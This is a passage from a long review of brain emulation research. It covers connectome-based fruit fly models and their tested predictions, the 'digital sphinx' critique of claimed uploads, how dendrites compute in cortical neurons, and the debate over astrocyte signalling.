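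Feeding was a good test case because the brain map includes both the neurons that taste sugar and the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis in response, so the model could cover the whole path from sensation to movement. When the researchers activated the sugar neurons, the motor neuron MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 shuffled networks. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had chosen W_syn to make this pathway work.

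### How often the predictions held

The more informative tests check results that the model wasn't fitted to produce. In the largest one, the researchers predicted which of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region would make MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which light activates one of these types, shone a light on ten flies per type and watched whether the proboscis moved.

The model predicted that 11 neuron types would trigger the proboscis movement, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also triggered the movement. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types don't trigger the movement, so a rule that always predicts "no movement" would have scored 87%. Of the 14 types that do trigger it, the model found ten.

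Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the 106-type screen, 84% did. The model was better at identifying neurons that take part in a behaviour than neurons the behaviour depends on. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight of them activate MN9. Flies need five of these types to respond normally to sugar, but the model identified only three of the five by the researchers' main criterion.

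Some of the successful predictions were new. For example, researchers had thought that the little-understood Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress proboscis extension when the fly tasted weak sugar but could not fully block it when the sugar was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

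Another case shows why running the model can help more than just reading the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. Based on the map alone, both groups should activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, and its excitatory effect on the grooming neuron appears only when those three are switched off. Nobody had tested this explanation in flies when the paper came out.

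### Where the fly model fails

The model's errors follow from what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and it probably works by silencing a second inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Shiu and colleagues expect the same problem in any circuit where ongoing inhibition matters.

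The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. The researchers suspected that it signals with neuropeptides, so in that cell type only, they suppressed a gene that flies need to make them. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. A synapse count contains no information about this kind of signal.

The results don't depend much on the exact value of W_syn. Lowering it by 30% reduced accuracy from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%. Whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory matters much more. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%.

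This success is consistent with the crab experiments, in which ion-channel densities mattered more than synaptic strengths, because most of the fly tests check only whether a signal that enters at one point reaches another. The crab's rhythm, by contrast, depends on when each cell fires, and much of that timing comes from the cell's own channels. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the fly model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they warn that it may reproduce precise dynamics poorly.

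The model includes enough neurons to count as whole-brain by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard. It is doubtful whether it meets their requirement to represent the diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

### Training the missing parameters

Another way to estimate missing values is to use what the circuit is known to do. Jakob Macke told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from A to B, but not which route it actually takes. Macke worked with Lappalainen, Turaga and colleagues on a 2024 model of the visual system, which makes up most of the fly's brain. They fixed the connections according to the connectome and trained the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion in films.

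The team then compared the trained network with recordings from living flies, which it hadn't used for training. The model accurately predicts which neurons respond to different visual stimuli, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. In the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, Turaga stresses that the only measurements used to make these predictions were of a dead brain's wiring.

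This is strong evidence that wiring and function are closely linked in the fly's visual system. However, Shiu and colleagues note that models of this kind need a clearly defined task and many more free parameters, 734 in one case compared with one in their own model. Motion detection is a reasonable guess at the task for a visual circuit, but it is much harder to name a task that would constrain a model of the circuits behind hunger, let alone those behind a person's sense of humour.

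### The "uploaded" fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026, the San Francisco neurotechnology company Eon Systems announced the "upload" of a fly's brain and released a video in which the brain controls a virtual body. The work builds on the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The announcement (reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*) credits that model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result of the 106-type screen, where always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%.

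Eon combined a fly connectome with a published model of the fly's body and part of its visual system, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The company joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Eon hadn't published its method in detail, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the simulated fly's walking came from the connectome rather than the training.

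About two weeks later, Brunton and colleagues (2026) presented a deliberately absurd counterpart in *The digital sphinx*, connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to the body of a fly. As in Shiu's model, the number of synapses set the strength of each connection and the neurotransmitter set its sign. Signals from the fly's joints went to the worm's sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial network learned to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into commands for the fly's six legs, with recordings of real walking flies as its target. The creature walked realistically, although worms have no legs and fly legs have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

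Realistic walking is weak evidence for a brain model if a trained network sits between the brain and the legs, because that network can produce most of the walking itself. This doesn't undermine Shiu's 2024 study, which had no trained network at the output and compared its predictions with new experiments. The visual-system model was trained, but its builders tested its predictions of neural activity, not its performance on the task it had learned.

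The sphinx doesn't show that the wiring is irrelevant. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they didn't try one. One of the three *eLife* reviewers asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. The other two noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending and that walking is also rhythmic. The trained network may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and passed it on to the legs. If so, the method might fail for less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

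One reviewer also asked how the team could have recognised the model as meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. If they had used a fly connectome and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and the video would not have shown whether the brain was contributing. Finding that out would require another test, such as silencing particular neurons and checking whether the model goes wrong in the same way as a real fly with the same neurons silenced.

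The sphinx also doesn't show how good Eon's fly is. Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way, and that it was unclear whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" as better names. Shiu added that the company partly intended to show that the work is exciting and no longer science fiction.

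### Does the real wiring make a better controller?

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control the reviewers wanted, using a fly connectome and a fly body. They trained four networks in the same way to control walking and turning. One used the real connectome, and another used a rewired version that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but changed its partners. The third was a fully random graph, and the fourth was a standard artificial neural network with more parameters than the connectome model. The table shows each network's average error in the direction the simulated fly faced.

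| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random graph | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Standard neural network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The network with the real wiring also learned faster than the alternatives, which suggests that a fly's connectome contains useful information about how to control its body. But three networks with the wrong wiring could still keep the fly roughly on course in a straight line, which confirms the warning from the sphinx.

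A good controller can still be a poor emulation. About 24% of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which Jin and colleagues treat as excitatory and Shiu and colleagues treat as inhibitory. In Shiu's model, changing this assumption removed the effect of bitter tastes. In the model by Jin and colleagues, training can compensate for a wrong sign because it adjusts properties of every neuron, as well as the networks that handle input and output. Even a version of their model that ignored synapse counts and neurotransmitters did better than the three alternatives.

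### Connectomes that reach the legs

FlyWire maps the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. A walking model based on FlyWire therefore needs a substitute for the cord, usually a trained network. Shiu and colleagues could trace feeding to a motor neuron, but grooming only as far as the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the cord.

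Two fly connectomes published in 2026 include both the brain and the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes the nervous system of a female with about 160,000 neurons. Over 3.5 years, 155 proofreaders spent about 39 person-years correcting the automatic tracing. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the map of a male in *A connectomics milestone*. That map contains 166,691 neurons, according to Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*.

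In the female map, the neurons that control a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. Longer connections between brain and cord link these local loops, and the regions for learning and navigation seem to control them indirectly. If this is right, a model that pairs a brain with a trained output network has replaced much of the machinery that produces movement in a real fly. However, the team inferred these influences from synapse counts and warns that these estimates are no substitute for experiments. The map is also incomplete, since only 18% of the synapses that the software detected have an identified neuron on both sides.

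The male connectome prompted many amateur projects. Within days, programmers had connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that in the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the program translates neural activity into button presses, and damage to the player activates two dopamine cells as a learning signal.

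To work as a fly does, such a system needs a full loop in which sensing changes brain activity, brain activity moves the body, and movement changes what the animal senses next. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for these projects' source code and found that most don't demonstrate the full loop. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time with music, had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw. Its creator acknowledged that it can't play other songs. Other projects train a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjust the connectome's own connections until the output looks right, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome irrelevant.

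The new maps make a more honest attempt possible, because modellers can now follow a signal from a sense organ to a leg's motor neuron entirely through mapped connections. They still have to find out how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes, how each neuron responds and how much force each muscle produces. Mineault considers a complete loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

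### From flies to mammals

Flies may be an unusually favourable case. Mineault points out that their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that the wiring determines much of what a circuit does. For instance, one set of neurons forms a physical ring that works as a compass. The connections make a patch of activity move around the ring as the fly turns, so someone who sees the wiring can guess what the ring does. In the mammalian cortex, learning determines much more of what a circuit does.

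Because flies are similar to one another, modellers can apply findings from one fly to others. Researchers mapping the female connectome could match 93% of the neurons in the central brain and nerve cord to cell types known from other maps or earlier studies. Researchers can also breed flies in which light activates the same type of neuron in every animal, which is how Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions. They could also take electrical properties from earlier experiments on other flies. Measurements from other animals are a much poorer guide to circuits that a mammal's own experience has shaped.

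Shiu's simplest assumption, a single value of W_syn, would also be harder to defend for the cortex. It makes all synapses equally strong, so only their number matters. That may be good enough for a fly's innate feeding reflex. But if learning strengthens some cortical synapses and weakens others, a model that gives them all the same strength loses part of what the animal has learned. Cortical neurons are also active all the time, so the problem that made the model wrong about Phantom would affect far more of the brain.

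Nobody can yet test this properly in a mammal. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain. Researchers can't repeat the feeding experiment there because the piece contains no complete path from a sense organ to a muscle, and the model would need input from neurons that aren't on the map.

The contrast between flies and mammals isn't absolute. Mammals also have inborn circuits, such as those for breathing and swallowing, and wiring may explain these about as well as it explains feeding in flies. Flies also learn from experience. For example, males remember being rejected by a female. Genetically identical flies also differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and these preferences can last for days.

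Flies could therefore provide a first test of whether a connectome captures what an individual has learned. Researchers could train some flies to avoid a smell, map their brains and those of untrained flies, and check whether models built from the maps show the difference. None of the fly models described here was part of such a test. The experiment would be expensive at present, since proofreading the map of one female fly took 39 person-years.

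## Do dendrites compute, and does an emulation need them?

Shiu's fly model ignores where on a neuron an input arrives. This simplification is hardest to defend for pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that extends towards the surface of the brain and ends in fine branches called the tuft. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) explain in *Local processors* that the basal branches mainly receive incoming sensory signals, while the apical branches mainly receive feedback from other brain areas.

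Many dendritic branches respond more than proportionally to their input, though neuroscientists long regarded dendrites as passive cables. In a passive dendrite, two neighbouring inputs together have slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects, because both pull the voltage towards the same level and the second has less far to pull it. If all dendrites worked this way, a point neuron with a suitable weight for each synapse would be a fair approximation.

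### How a branch amplifies its input

Excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors also need the voltage across the membrane to rise, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks their pore. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the fraction of NMDA conductance that is free of this block at a voltage V, in millivolts:

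G(V) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077·V) · [Mg²⁺] / 3.57)

At 1 millimolar magnesium, G is about 0.01 at −75 millivolts, 0.14 at −40 and 0.43 at −20. The electrical force driving current into the cell weakens as the voltage rises, but over this range the unblocking has a larger effect, so the same synapse passes about seven times as much NMDA current at −40 millivolts as at −75.

A few active synapses raise the local voltage. This unblocks NMDA receptors, which let in more current and raise the voltage further. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, the feedback becomes self-sustaining and produces an NMDA spike. According to Hu and colleagues, such a spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch.

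Voltage-gated channels, like those in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, produce two other kinds of dendritic spike. Sodium spikes are small and local and last a few milliseconds. Calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, can last for hundreds of milliseconds and often make the cell body fire a burst. Spikes from the cell body also travel back up the dendrites. If one reaches the apical branches while they are receiving feedback, the combination can trigger a calcium spike that neither would have triggered alone. A pyramidal neuron can therefore detect that a sensory signal and a feedback signal have arrived together.

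### The two-layer neuron

Bartlett Mel and colleagues found that dendrites have their own thresholds and response curves, distinct from those of the whole cell, as Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) recounts. Yiota Poirazi was among the researchers who saw that a single neuron might therefore work like a small network. The simplest version of this idea has two layers:

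y = g( Σ_j a_j · s( Σ_i w_ij · x_i ) )

Here x_i is the activity of input i, and w_ij is the strength of its synapse on branch j. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through a response curve s. The cell body multiplies each branch's result by a_j, the strength of that branch's influence. It then adds up the products and applies its own curve g to give the output y.

If s is a straight line through the origin, the formula reduces to a point neuron, because the cell body receives a weighted sum of all the inputs. If s is curved, the result also depends on how the inputs are distributed across branches, which a point neuron ignores. For example, if s squares its input, four active synapses of strength 1 contribute 4² = 16 on a single branch, but only 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 on four separate branches of equal influence.

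### Exclusive-or in a single branch

A common test of computing power is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. A point neuron with a positive threshold θ can't do this. Each input alone has to reach θ, so both together reach at least 2θ, when they should stay below θ. A two-layer neuron can do it with two branches, if X excites the first and inhibits the second while Y does the reverse.

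Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a type of dendritic spike that could make one branch sufficient. They placed electrodes on the dendrites and cell bodies of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, near the cortical surface, using brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Current injected into the dendrite set off calcium spikes, which were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them. Unlike spikes in the cell body, they shrank as the current increased.

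The average decline fits an exponential curve with a decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. If I is the input as a multiple of that threshold, the height of the dendritic spike is roughly

s(I) = 43.8 mV · e^(−(I − 1)/0.39) for I ≥ 1, and 0 for I < 1

where 43.8 millivolts is the average height at threshold. Suppose X and Y each supply 1.1 times the threshold current, and the cell body fires if the dendritic spike exceeds 20 millivolts:

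| X | Y | Input to branch | Dendritic spike | Cell body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | none | silent |
| on | off | 1.1 | 34 mV | fires |
| off | on | 1.1 | 34 mV | fires |
| on | on | 2.2 | 2 mV | silent |

This arithmetic assumes that the two currents add perfectly, and it ignores the voltage they would produce at the cell body without a dendritic spike. In the recordings, dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire in 20 of 37 cells. Of the 12 cells in which they did so repeatedly, four fired less as the dendritic current increased. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated exclusive-or only in a compartment model, with 25 synapses for each input. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, add that recordings from human dendrites are not yet consistent. Gidon's cells were more excitable than the equivalent rodent cells, while another team had found human cells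 in the deeper layer 5 to be less excitable than those of rats.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with less artificial input in models of three human neurons. When each synapse fired at random times, averaging 10 or 40 times a second, the exclusive-or pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every arrangement they repeated. When all the synapses of a pathway fired together just once, the pattern did not appear. In the model, the suppression comes from depolarization block, a state in which the voltage stays so high that the cell can't produce new spikes. The effect of a single volley fades too quickly to maintain this state.

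The number of synapses needed to cause the block also depends on how fast they fire. In one simulation, 140 synapses made the cell body fire when each received 10 inputs a second, but silenced it when each received 40. The same wiring can therefore compute different functions at different levels of activity. Li and colleagues built Gidon's shrinking spike into their model, so the result isn't independent evidence that living neurons compute exclusive-or, and they acknowledge that this claim still needs to be tested by experiment.

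For an emulation, the important feature is that a branch's response can fall when its input rises. A single branch unit with the right response curve could reproduce the table above, and a slow variable tracking recent input could represent the block, so neither requires hundreds of compartments.

### How large a network can imitate one neuron?

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure the complexity of everything a neuron does, not only exclusive-or, by training artificial neural networks to imitate one. The networks received the same input spikes as the neuron and had to predict whether it would fire in each millisecond.

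The researchers started with an integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) could imitate. They then tried a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. A good fit required a network with seven layers of 128 units each, though the version of the paper published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did about equally well. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other features of the cell also add some complexity.

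The networks in this study were trained on the output of a neuron model, with no data from a living cell, so any mistake in the model's channels or synapses would carry over. The result therefore doesn't establish that a cortical neuron is equivalent to a deep network, though it is often taken to mean that. Beniaguev and colleagues also describe their estimate of complexity as an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training failed to find.

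Their accuracy score can also mislead. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The seven-layer network scored 0.991, and the network that imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron scored 0.997. But at the setting they used for illustration, the network predicted a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds without one. That is about two false spikes a second, while the neuron itself fired only 2.1 times a second. Many of the false spikes were probably near misses, since the predicted spikes tended to fall within several milliseconds of real ones.

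The result is partly good news for brain emulation, because the seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. Beniaguev and colleagues also propose a scheme in which learning changes only the weights of the first layer, which represent the synapses. Every neuron of the same type could then share one fixed set of deeper layers. But this would work only if experience doesn't change the dendrites themselves.

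### When one nonlinearity is enough

Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, reached a very different conclusion. They gave a compartment model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, then adjusted the inputs until the voltage in the model's dendrites resembled recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. They then removed the cell's ability to fire and tried to predict the remaining voltage at the cell body with much simpler models.

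A single-unit model, which added up all the inputs and applied one nonlinear curve to the total, explained about 90% of the variation in voltage. A model with 23 separate dendritic units explained 91.5%. For a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, the single-unit model did similarly well, but a version with two layers and five units explained more than 95%. For a granule cell, a small neuron in the cerebellum, simple addition was enough to reach 95%.

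NMDA receptors and active channels still have an effect, even though the simple model succeeds. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them from the dendrites, simple addition still worked, but each excitatory input had a much smaller and briefer effect. Under busy conditions, the active mechanisms mostly changed the size and duration of each input's effect. A point neuron can include that change if its synapses have suitable time courses.

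The study also raises doubts about experiments that stimulate a few synapses in a slice of tissue, the source of much of the evidence for dendritic computation. Some model neurons amplified their input in such a test and others didn't, yet their voltages were nearly the same under lifelike input. Two other model neurons looked the same in the simple test but behaved very differently under lifelike input. They differed in whether their NMDA receptors became less responsive with repeated use, which matters only when the same synapse fires several times.

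Other evidence suggests that much of a neuron's dendritic tree acts together. *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* (Fogel and Ujfalussy, 2026) used a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron and found that cell-wide changes dominated the voltage, even though the outer branches produced many local spikes. *The dendritic engram* reports that most imaging studies in living animals find that dendritic activity closely follows activity in the cell body. But these studies detect calcium, and every spike that travels back from the cell body lets calcium into the dendrites. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the neuron's output rather than its input.

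### How both results can be true

Part of the difference comes from what the models had to predict. The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in its neuron's voltage, not much more than Ujfalussy's single unit did in a different cell. Predicting spikes to the millisecond is harder. If a model explains 90% of the variation in voltage, its typical error is √0.1, or about a third, of the typical fluctuation. If the voltage typically fluctuates by 5 millivolts, the error is about 1.6 millivolts. If the voltage is also climbing towards threshold at half a millivolt per millisecond, an error of that size shifts the predicted spike by about three milliseconds. If the voltage peaks near the threshold, the error can make the model add or miss a spike. Ujfalussy and colleagues found that extra dendritic units mainly helped to predict large rises in voltage, which are the ones most likely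 to produce spikes.

The inputs and cells also differed. To vary the input widely, Beniaguev and colleagues activated synapses at random across the whole dendritic tree and kept changing the rates. Ujfalussy and colleagues used grouped inputs that matched a particular set of recordings. When they tried other patterns, simple addition still explained at least 80% of the variation, but they refitted the model each time, so it is less clear how well a simple model fitted to one state, such as quiet waking, would work in another. Layer 5 cells also have a longer apical dendrite than most layer 2/3 cells, with a zone that produces large calcium spikes.

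Whether this error matters for an emulation depends on how much of it a network can tolerate. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, a model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. If a neuron combines 100 inputs whose errors are independent, the relative error in the total is ten times smaller than in a single input. But leaving out dendritic spikes would affect every pyramidal neuron in a similar way, so the errors wouldn't cancel and could shift the activity of a whole region.

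Dendritic spikes may help the brain tolerate timing errors. In *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter*, Burger, Rule and O'Leary (2026) simulated a neuron whose voltage fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. When the arrival times of its inputs varied by about 10 milliseconds, the neuron needed hundreds of inputs to respond reliably. Long dendritic spikes solved this problem because a branch that had received its input stayed active until the other branches received theirs.

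Burger and colleagues modeled each dendritic branch as a simple unit that switches on at a threshold and stays on for a fixed time. A small network with these units could sort points into three classes despite irregular timing. The task was very simple, and the model didn't include inhibition that varies over time. But if the cortex works this way, an emulation may not need millisecond accuracy from each neuron, provided it includes the long-lasting dendritic spikes that make timing errors harmless.

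### The same cortex built twice

Testing this properly requires a whole network. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Brain Science modeled part of the mouse visual cortex in two versions of about 230,000 neurons each, one with compartment models and the other with point neurons (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020, *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits*). Every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections (Allen Institute, *About the model*). The team also fitted both kinds of neuron to the same electrical recordings (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2019, *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models*).

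In their 2020 paper on the finished models, Billeh and colleagues reported that the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates. This is encouraging for point neurons, but the comparison was lenient. Many different patterns of activity can have the same distribution of firing rates. The team also adjusted connection strengths to match recordings from mice, which could hide the effects of a missing mechanism. Most importantly, the compartment neurons had passive dendrites, with active channels only in their cell bodies. The result therefore suggests a dendrite's shape matters little for firing rates in this circuit, but is weak evidence about dendritic spikes.

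### Two learning rules in one neuron

Dendrites affect which synapses change during learning, as well as how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama (2025) repeatedly imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of living mice that were learning a movement. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* reports their main finding, that synapses in different regions of the same neuron follow different learning rules.

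On basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron itself fired. On apical dendrites, they tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours. In simplified form, the change in the strength of synapse i is

basal: Δw_i ∝ x_i · y

apical: Δw_i ∝ x_i · Σ_k x_k

where x_i is the synapse's activity, y is the neuron's firing, and the sum covers nearby synapses k. If the neuron stays silent, y is zero and the basal synapse doesn't strengthen, but the apical one still can. The researchers tested this by preventing the neurons from firing. Basal synapses then strengthened less, while apical learning continued as before. Wright told PsyPost (*Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*) that the result challenges the usual assumption of a single rule for the whole neuron.

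A similar difference appeared in the auditory cortex of mice that had learned to fear a sound. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) found that responses to the sound grew in the tuft but not in the basal dendrites, and that the neurons fired more as a result.

A standard point neuron can't follow the apical rule because it has no record of which synapses are neighbours. An emulation could label each synapse as apical or basal and store a list of the synapses near it, which may be enough to follow the rule without simulating the voltage in each branch. An electron microscope scan already shows where every synapse is, so this would need no new kind of measurement.

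This shortcut may fail if the two rules are effects of one underlying process. *Unifying Long-Term Plasticity Rules for Excitatory Synapses by Modeling Dendrites* (Ebner, Clopath and colleagues, 2019) showed in simulations that a single set of mechanisms can produce different learning outcomes at different places on a dendrite, because the local voltage differs. If Wright's two rules arise this way, a compartment model with the right mechanisms would reproduce both of them and any exceptions, while a point neuron would have only the rules its builders included.

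Learning can also change the branch itself. When synapses on some hippocampal neurons strengthen, the nearby dendrite becomes more excitable, as *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* describes. In the two-layer formula, this would change the curve s or the weight a_j for one branch. It would also undermine the plan to let all neurons of a type share the same deeper layers. A standard scan shows where a synapse is, but not the ion channels that partly determine a branch's excitability.

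### Which dendritic features need compartments?

Researchers still disagree about the smallest part of a dendrite that matters, with proposals ranging from a whole dendritic region to a single spine. The table gives the simplest treatment that seems likely to work for each feature. Nobody has yet tested these treatments together in a large network.

| Feature | Simplest treatment likely to work |
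|---|---|
| Distant inputs arrive weaker and later | Point neuron with a separate strength and time course for each synapse |
| NMDA receptors enlarge and prolong responses to busy, steady input | Point neuron with adjusted time courses and one nonlinear curve |
| Neighbouring inputs set off a spike in one branch | One unit per branch, with a threshold and a duration |
| Too much input silences a branch | One unit per branch, with a falling response curve and a slow variable |
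| Apical input and a spike from the cell body together trigger a calcium spike | At least two compartments |
| Apical and basal synapses learn by different rules | A location label and a list of neighbours for each synapse, or compartments if learning depends on local voltage |
| Learning makes a branch more excitable | One slow variable per branch, whose value the scan would have to supply |

A model of species-typical activity could probably use point neurons for many cells, including granule cells. For pyramidal neurons in a working human mind, the evidence favours something between a point neuron and a full compartment model, with at least two compartments and perhaps a few dozen branch units. This would need more computing power than point neurons but far less than giving each synapse its own compartment. Dendritic detail matters most for an emulation that has to learn for years, because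 dendrites help determine which synapses strengthen.

These estimates rely heavily on rodent data and models. Human layer 2/3 neurons can produce NMDA spikes, but less readily than rodent neurons, according to *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*. The most useful experiment would record all of a neuron's inputs and its output in a living animal, then test how many dendritic units a model needs to predict the output from the inputs. Ujfalussy and colleagues used a compartment model in 2018 because no such recordings existed, and Fogel and Ujfalussy still had to rely on one in 2026 because researchers couldn't measure the currents throughout a real neuron's dendrites.

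## Do glial cells process information?

The fly and cortex models described so far contain no glial cells. A model can use a constant to represent glia's upkeep of ions and nutrients, as it can for the circulation, but a constant can't represent any glial state that varies with experience and changes what neurons do. Evidence for such states has grown since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, mostly for astrocytes.

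### How astrocytes signal

An astrocyte has a dense tree of fine branches that fills its own patch of tissue, with almost no overlap between neighbours. A single human astrocyte can reach up to 2 million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge*. The finest branches are sheets called leaflets, less than 250 nanometres thick, which wrap around synapses. Yamamoto and Takano (2025) report in *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* that leaflets enclose about 90% of excitatory synapses in clusters and about 10% individually.

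Astrocytes don't fire spikes. Their main internal signal is the concentration of calcium, which can rise locally or throughout the cell. A local rise next to a synapse lasts from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. Norepinephrine, a neuromodulator that some neurons release during arousal, can raise calcium in the whole cell for tens of seconds.

Researchers discovered this kind of signalling by accident. In 1989 Steve Finkbeiner, a graduate student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale, added the neurotransmitter glutamate to a dish of brain cells and saw waves of calcium pass from one astrocyte to the next. The following year, Smith's team proposed that astrocytes might form a long-range signalling system in the brain.

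### The dispute over gliotransmission

The calcium waves showed that astrocytes respond to a chemical that neurons release, but not that astrocytes affect neurons in return. Many researchers came to believe that rising calcium makes astrocytes release signalling chemicals, a process called gliotransmission. The proposed chemicals include glutamate, ATP (also the cell's energy carrier) and D-serine, which helps open the NMDA receptors involved in strengthening synapses.

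Genetic experiments cast doubt on this idea. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, describes mice with a foreign receptor that let researchers raise calcium in astrocytes alone, and other mice without IP3R2, a channel that releases stored calcium inside astrocytes. Neither change notably affected excitatory transmission in hippocampal slices. Yamamoto and Takano acknowledge that mice without IP3R2 also show largely normal synaptic strengthening and complex behaviour. Other critics doubt that D-serine comes from astrocytes at all.

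Supporters reply that local calcium signals survive in these mice and that other channels may compensate for the missing one. They also point out that the result depends on how researchers stimulate the cell. In one study, releasing calcium directly inside astrocytes made them release glutamate, but activating their surface receptors did not. These replies explain why the negative results aren't conclusive, but they don't show that gliotransmission matters in a healthy animal.

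The search for a natural example became easier in 2013 and 2014, when two teams found that startling a mouse reliably activates its astrocytes, apparently through norepinephrine. Shining light in the eyes or touching the whiskers had activated them only some of the time. The results suggested looking for the effects of astrocytes in changes to the state of the whole brain, such as waking or alarm, rather than in fast signals between individual neurons.

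### How a zebrafish gives up

Larval zebrafish swim to hold their position when the scene around them moves. Misha Ahrens's laboratory held fish in place, left their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. Normally the stripes shifted when a fish swam, as if it were making progress. When the researchers switched off this feedback, the fish swam harder, gave up after about 20 seconds and stayed still for tens of seconds before trying again.

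In 2019 the laboratory reported that neurons releasing norepinephrine fire when swimming fails, and that calcium then builds up in radial astrocytes, the fish's equivalent of mammalian astrocytes. According to Quanta Magazine, fish never stopped swimming when the researchers disabled these astrocytes with a laser, but stopped right away when the researchers activated them.

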